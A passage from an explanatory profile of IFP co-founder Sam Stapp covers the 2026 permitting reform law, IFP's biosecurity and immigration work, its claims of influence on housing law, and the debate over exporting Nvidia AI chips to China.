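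The Democratic leaders of the House made that objection in stronger terms. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026), they said the bill "guts" NEPA, undermines the sovereignty of tribes and "eliminates judicial review". The claim about judicial review goes too far, because opponents can still sue and win. But winning may achieve little if a company can keep building while the agency corrects its review, because the project may be finished first. The comment rule has a similar weakness, since residents who hear about a project late will have lost their chance to sue. Kinsey (2026), in *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms*, reported that opponents also raised concerns about pollution, public lands and the voice of local communities.

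Some critics wanted only part of the bill. Jared Huffman, the Democrat in line to chair the House Natural Resources Committee, thought it would be better for the climate if it kept the transmission measures and dropped the changes to environmental law. Trembath (2026) rejected this on the merits in *On Anti-BAAJA Bullshit*, but there was also a simpler political obstacle, which was that Republicans had little reason to vote for just the measures Democrats liked best.

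Democrats had just done well in the midterm elections, and some in the party wanted to wait for the next Congress and write a bill they liked better. Stapp wrote his essay in reply to them, as its title indicates. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's Democratic authors, agreed with Stapp and said the bill was the closest Congress had come to something that could become law. Waiting was risky because a new bill would still have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

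Stapp emphasised that union workers supported the bill but acknowledged that the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council opposed it. Gearino and Lavelle (2026), in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, likewise found that clean energy and fossil fuel advocates were on the same side, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. The House passed the bill 249 to 176, with only 46 Democrats in favour and 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans against.

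Regunberg (2026) argues in *The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors* that the result exposed the wider abundance movement as a right-wing enterprise. The House vote gives his argument some support, since more than three-quarters of House Democrats voted against the bill. But two of the four senators who led the negotiations were Democrats, and Stapp considers them among the Senate's leading climate hawks.

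IFP's contribution is hard to judge. Noah Smith, introducing Stapp's essay, put the institute "at the forefront of promoting and explaining" the bill and recommended a guide to it by Mackenzie. But Smith is friendly to IFP, and his remark doesn't show that the institute changed the bill's text or won votes for it. There is better evidence that IFP influenced the language of the debate. The coalition letter that Hochman published in September 2025 used the phrase "litigation doom loop" and linked to IFP for it. The letter is not wholly independent evidence, though, because Hochman works at the Foundation for American Innovation, which has ties to IFP.

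The law also passed in a way that the "Secret Congress" theory did not predict, after a public fight inside the Democratic Party in which the party's House leaders opposed it. Its practical effects will take longer to appear because agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

### Biosecurity and immigration

In biosecurity, Stapp has mostly asked for more government oversight. His first piece on the subject, in December 2022, answered the Environmental Protection Agency's request for ideas on indoor air quality. He urged research into far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs in occupied rooms and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than the light from ordinary germicidal lamps. In October 2023 he responded to the White House science office on "dual-use" research, meaning work on pathogens that could be used to fight a disease or to spread one.

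Three months later he called on Congress to strengthen the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins. Two weeks after the 2024 election, he proposed five biosecurity steps for the incoming Trump administration. He addressed most of this work to officials who were already writing a rule or about to take office, which fits IFP's preference for tractable issues.

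Stapp wants stricter checks on laboratories and looser ones on construction. These positions are compatible if the strictness of a check should depend on the worst that could happen without it. A virus that escapes from a laboratory could kill millions of people, unlike a badly placed solar farm. But the same reasoning would justify keeping strict reviews for the most hazardous construction projects, and BAAJA's limits on lawsuits apply to far more than solar farms and power lines.

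IFP's latest biosecurity campaign was an open letter it organised with the Foundation for American Innovation in June 2026, asking Congress to require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders for material that could go into a biological weapon. According to IFP, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The institute does not say what part Stapp played.

He has published less on immigration, which was Watney's area. *The Case for High-Skilled Immigration Reform*, from August 2022, is his only piece on the subject in IFP's list. He still raises the issue, though. In July 2026 he told *Fortune* that he liked the White House's experiments in science funding, but that its report had missed America's biggest advantage, the ability to attract and keep scientists from around the world.

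His colleagues have taken more detailed positions, and they don't always side with employers or foreign graduates. Optional Practical Training lets many foreign students work in the United States for a time after they finish their degrees, and they and their employers are often exempt from payroll taxes. When two Republicans introduced a bill to end the exemption, Jeremy Neufeld, IFP's director of immigration policy, said it would raise $32 billion and bring fairness to the programme, as IFP (2026) reported in May. In October the institute came out against a proposed $100,000 fee on science and engineering graduates in the same programme, saying it would "devastate" the country's most important source of global talent.

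### A larger institute and a claim of influence

IFP had four staff in February 2022. An older, undated version of its team page lists 18 people besides the founders, and by May 2026 it had a team of 35. That month it advertised for a software engineer to give the team the reach of a think tank ten times its size. It has also hired an editorial director and several operations staff. Specialists now do some of the work that the founders had wanted each researcher to do.

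A larger staff makes it harder to credit Stapp personally with what the institute achieves. For example, IFP wrote that its infrastructure team had analysed the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act as it moved through Congress and had "successfully argued for a more pro-supply package". The act, which became law in July 2026, changes federal environmental review, planning grants and the rules for factory-built homes to increase the supply of housing. It also restricts large investors' purchases of single-family houses.

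The clearest test of that claim is a dispute over "build-to-rent" houses, which companies build or buy new to rent out. According to Brian Potter, an infrastructure fellow at IFP, these houses now make up more than 7 percent of new homes started, up from less than 2 percent in the 1990s. An earlier version of the bill would have required large investors to sell them. Fewer investors would probably then have paid for new houses, so a measure meant to help home buyers could have reduced the number of homes.

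In a CNN report that IFP (2026) noted in April, Will Poff-Webster, who works on housing at IFP, criticised the Senate's restrictions on investors. In May he and three colleagues, Rohan Aras, Andrew Justus and Reed Schwartz, published a list of changes they wanted. The House removed the requirement to sell, and *Reason* magazine quoted Poff-Webster praising this change. The final law kept an exception for build-to-rent houses.

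The result is therefore close to what IFP had asked for, and press coverage confirms that its staff took part in the debate while Congress was still deciding. But journalists quoted Poff-Webster as a commentator on the bill, and no known account from outside the institute credits it with changing the text. Builders and large landlords also had a financial interest in defeating the same requirement, and Congress may have listened to them. IFP judges itself by counterfactual impact, and its claim to have had that impact on the housing law remains unproven.

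The most favourable outside judgement of the institute's record is from Coefficient Giving, one of its early funders. When Coefficient Giving announced that it had hired Watney, it praised the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" but gave no examples.

Stapp's part in the housing law is even less certain. He did not co-author the May list, and IFP credits the work to its infrastructure team. If he managed that team, as he probably did, he helped choose the issue and the people who worked on it. Whether the law produces more homes now depends largely on states and cities, as IFP argued in August.

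## What does Stapp say about AI and chip exports, on X and in the press?

Stapp opposes selling advanced AI chips to China. He said so most clearly in a post on X in December 2025. His colleagues at IFP wrote most of the detailed argument.

### Posts, interviews and quotations

Stapp used X, then called Twitter, in his policy work well before IFP existed. In 2020, for example, he posted a thread on the House antitrust report. The founders' "internet first" plan later made such posting part of the job.

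His longer articles have appeared on Truth on the Market, ProMarket and Noahpinion. He has explained his thinking at greatest length in interviews, including ones with Ben Yeoh, Richard Hanania and the podcast Tech Refactored around the time of IFP's launch. Reporters usually quote him more briefly, as *The Dispatch* did on environmental review in 2023 and *Fortune* did on White House science policy in July 2026.

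AI was not among IFP's first subjects, and none of the publications IFP lists under Stapp's name is about it. The emerging technology team that Tim Fist directed produces most of IFP's chip policy work.

### How the chip controls work

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a large AI model and to run it for users (inference). Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. From October 2022, anyone shipping the most advanced chips to China needed a federal licence, which officials would refuse by default (Pensalwar and colleagues, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system.

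BIS set its limits mainly by how fast a chip can calculate, so Nvidia designed weaker versions for China that stayed within them. One of them, the H800, went on sale in 2023, and the US government blocked it about seven months later. Nvidia also sold China the H20, which is slow at training but fast at inference.

### The H20 dispute

IFP made its case against the H20 in *The H20 Problem* in April 2025, which it does not list among Stapp's publications. IFP argued that the rules were written when inference mattered little for building advanced models. Developers had since begun using inference to produce training data and to let models reason longer before answering. The H20 was 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, which the government had already banned from sale to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s, or some 1.3 million chips at $12,000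 each.

IFP thought the order was probably already illegal. American rules forbid supplying even chips that are otherwise permitted for a "supercomputer" in China, meaning a system that can perform 200 quadrillion calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 performs 74 trillion, so 2,703 of them reach the limit, and IFP estimated that they would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet. To stay within the law, the three companies would have had to divide their chips among at least 494 clusters. Developers rarely do that by choice, because training is more efficient when many chips work closely together.

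That calculation makes a violation look likely, but IFP has weaker evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule. It calculated that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on a legal number of H20s, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months. But DeepSeek used H800s, which train models much faster. IFP also acknowledged that Tencent's published instructions mentioned H20s only for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model after its main training.

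Shortly after IFP published the report, Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the supercomputer rule to the H20. IFP had asked for this, but it had cited news reports that officials might already have H20 restrictions ready, so the timing is weak evidence of its influence. In July 2025 Trump lifted the block, allowing H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

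### Stapp on the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China its H200 chip, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. In an X post reported by Quartz, Stapp called this a "massive own goal". He wrote that the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20, until then the strongest chip approved for export. A longer extract from the post, in the article *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, includes his claim that America's advantage in computing power was the main thing keeping it ahead.

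Stapp's multiple of six is about right for raw calculating speed, which matters most in training new models. It overstates the difference for inference, or running existing models, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and IFP had objected to the H20 because it beat the H100 at inference.

Stapp's short post shows which side he took and how strongly he felt that week, but not how he would weigh Nvidia's lost sales against the security risk or whether he would accept a small quota of chips. Journalists also tend to quote the sharpest line, and Quartz introduced his as "even blunter" than Fist's. Fist had warned on the same occasion that the H200 outperformed anything China could make until 2028.

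In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, Stapp's colleagues Khan, Burga and others (2025) analysed in detail how the effects would vary with the number of chips sold. IFP published the report on 7 December, the day before Trump's announcement. A month earlier, the administration had decided against exporting a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and more powerful line.

The government later capped the number of chips that could be sold. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the initial cap at about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, rising as Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell more chips to American customers. IFP estimates that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 chips of the H200's generation each year, so the initial cap would equal one and a half to four years of Chinese production. This supports Stapp's "own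 goal" claim better than the comparison with the H20 does, because it compares the cap with what China could have made for itself.

### The case for selling

ITIF, the think tank that had hosted Stapp in 2019 and later supported his view of Amazon, disagreed with him about selling chips to China. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the sales would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, fund American research into next-generation chips, and keep China's leading AI companies dependent on American technology. ITIF objected only to the 25 percent fee, which it thought would undermine those benefits.

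Nvidia had made a similar argument about the weaker chip, the H20, writing on X that the controls "didn't slow China" and had only stifled American economic and technological leadership, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*. Stapp had also appealed to American technological leadership in 2021, when he opposed the House antitrust bills. Those bills would have restricted American companies at home, whereas the chip rules keep their products from a foreign competitor.

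IFP responded to concerns about lost revenue by arguing that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. If the government blocked a sale to China, Nvidia could use the same manufacturing capacity for chips that American or allied customers wanted. This argument holds only while the shortage lasts. It also doesn't address the longer-term worry that Chinese developers who rewrite their software for Huawei's chips may never return to Nvidia.

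IFP argued that Huawei could not yet fill the gap. In April 2025 it reported that Huawei's newest chip had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei might have parts for only around a million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) added that China's plan to build its own chip industry long predated the American controls, and that Beijing had signalled it would make companies keep using Huawei's products even if they could buy Nvidia's. If so, selling chips to China would create less dependence than ITIF hoped.

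Within a week of the announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the sales, said that China was "rejecting our chips" in favour of domestic ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). That counted against ITIF's prediction, but it also weakened Stapp's warning, since chips that China refuses to buy can't help it catch up. China's companies seem to have been keener to buy the chips than its government was. Carnegie noted reports that Alibaba and Tencent were pressing for access to the H200, and that Chinese developers consistently named the shortage of chips as their main obstacle.

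### AI risk and the lead over China

IFP's other AI proposals would speed up construction in the United States and prepare the government for more capable systems. In March 2025 Fist and colleagues sent the White House a plan for "Special Compute Zones", where the government would fast-track permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them. IFP (2025) suggested federal land, retired coal sites and areas with nuclear plants as locations. This is the part of IFP's AI work closest to Stapp's own subject, permitting.

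In August 2026 IFP made 23 recommendations about the prospect that AI systems will do more and more of the research that produces their successors. It considered them worth adopting however fast that happens. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they include giving the government more information about such research, protecting society against disruption, and developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other. IFP also wanted to extend the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks".

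IFP therefore sees chip controls partly as a safety measure, because a country that is well ahead can delay a dangerous system for testing without falling behind. But the policy could make an agreement harder to reach, because Beijing may see little reason to accept limits proposed by a government that is trying to hold it back. IFP replies that a larger lead would give Washington more leverage.

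IFP returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026 with *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which is also missing from its list of Stapp's publications. In it, IFP argued that the government could double the current lead by the end of 2027 with powers it already has.

Stapp runs an institute that takes AI risk seriously, and he presumably approves of its general direction. But that doesn't establish whether he endorses any of the 23 recommendations, or how dangerous he thinks AI is.

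### The controls in December 2026

Nvidia can still sell H200s to China with a licence, and the Commerce Department now considers applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. When Trump approved the sales, Nvidia welcomed the department's vetting of customers as part of a "thoughtful balance" (Fortune, 2025). That vetting has since drawn criticism. In November 2026 *The Information* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

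The government has meanwhile tightened the rules on renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still pay to use one over the internet in a data centre abroad. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against this, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. It took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS considered those countries likely routes for diverting chips to China.

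American rules on renting chips are therefore stricter than when Stapp wrote his post, though selling them is less restricted than it was the week before the post. Congress may also tighten export controls on the chips themselves. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has backed a bill to do so, Pensalwar and colleagues wrote on 1 December.

The next day the research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, whose estimates help to test IFP's position. In it, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds calculate that strict enforcement, including an end to the H200 licences, would raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 6 to 12 in 2027, IFP's own deadline. Doubling the advantage in chips would not necessarily double the lead in AI models.

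The American advantage in 2030 depends heavily on how fast China's own chipmakers expand. Under strict controls, it would be 17-fold if they expand slowly and 5-fold if they expand quickly. Goujon and Reynolds also consider a looser policy, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. The advantage would then be 5-fold with slow expansion and 3-fold with fast expansion.

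Nvidia argues that strict controls speed up China's chipmakers and looser ones hold them back. Even if that is entirely right, the American advantage in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy. In 2027 it would still be larger under strict controls, at twelvefold instead of sevenfold, so by this measure Stapp's side has the stronger argument. The estimates leave out the revenue Nvidia would lose and the chance China would retaliate.
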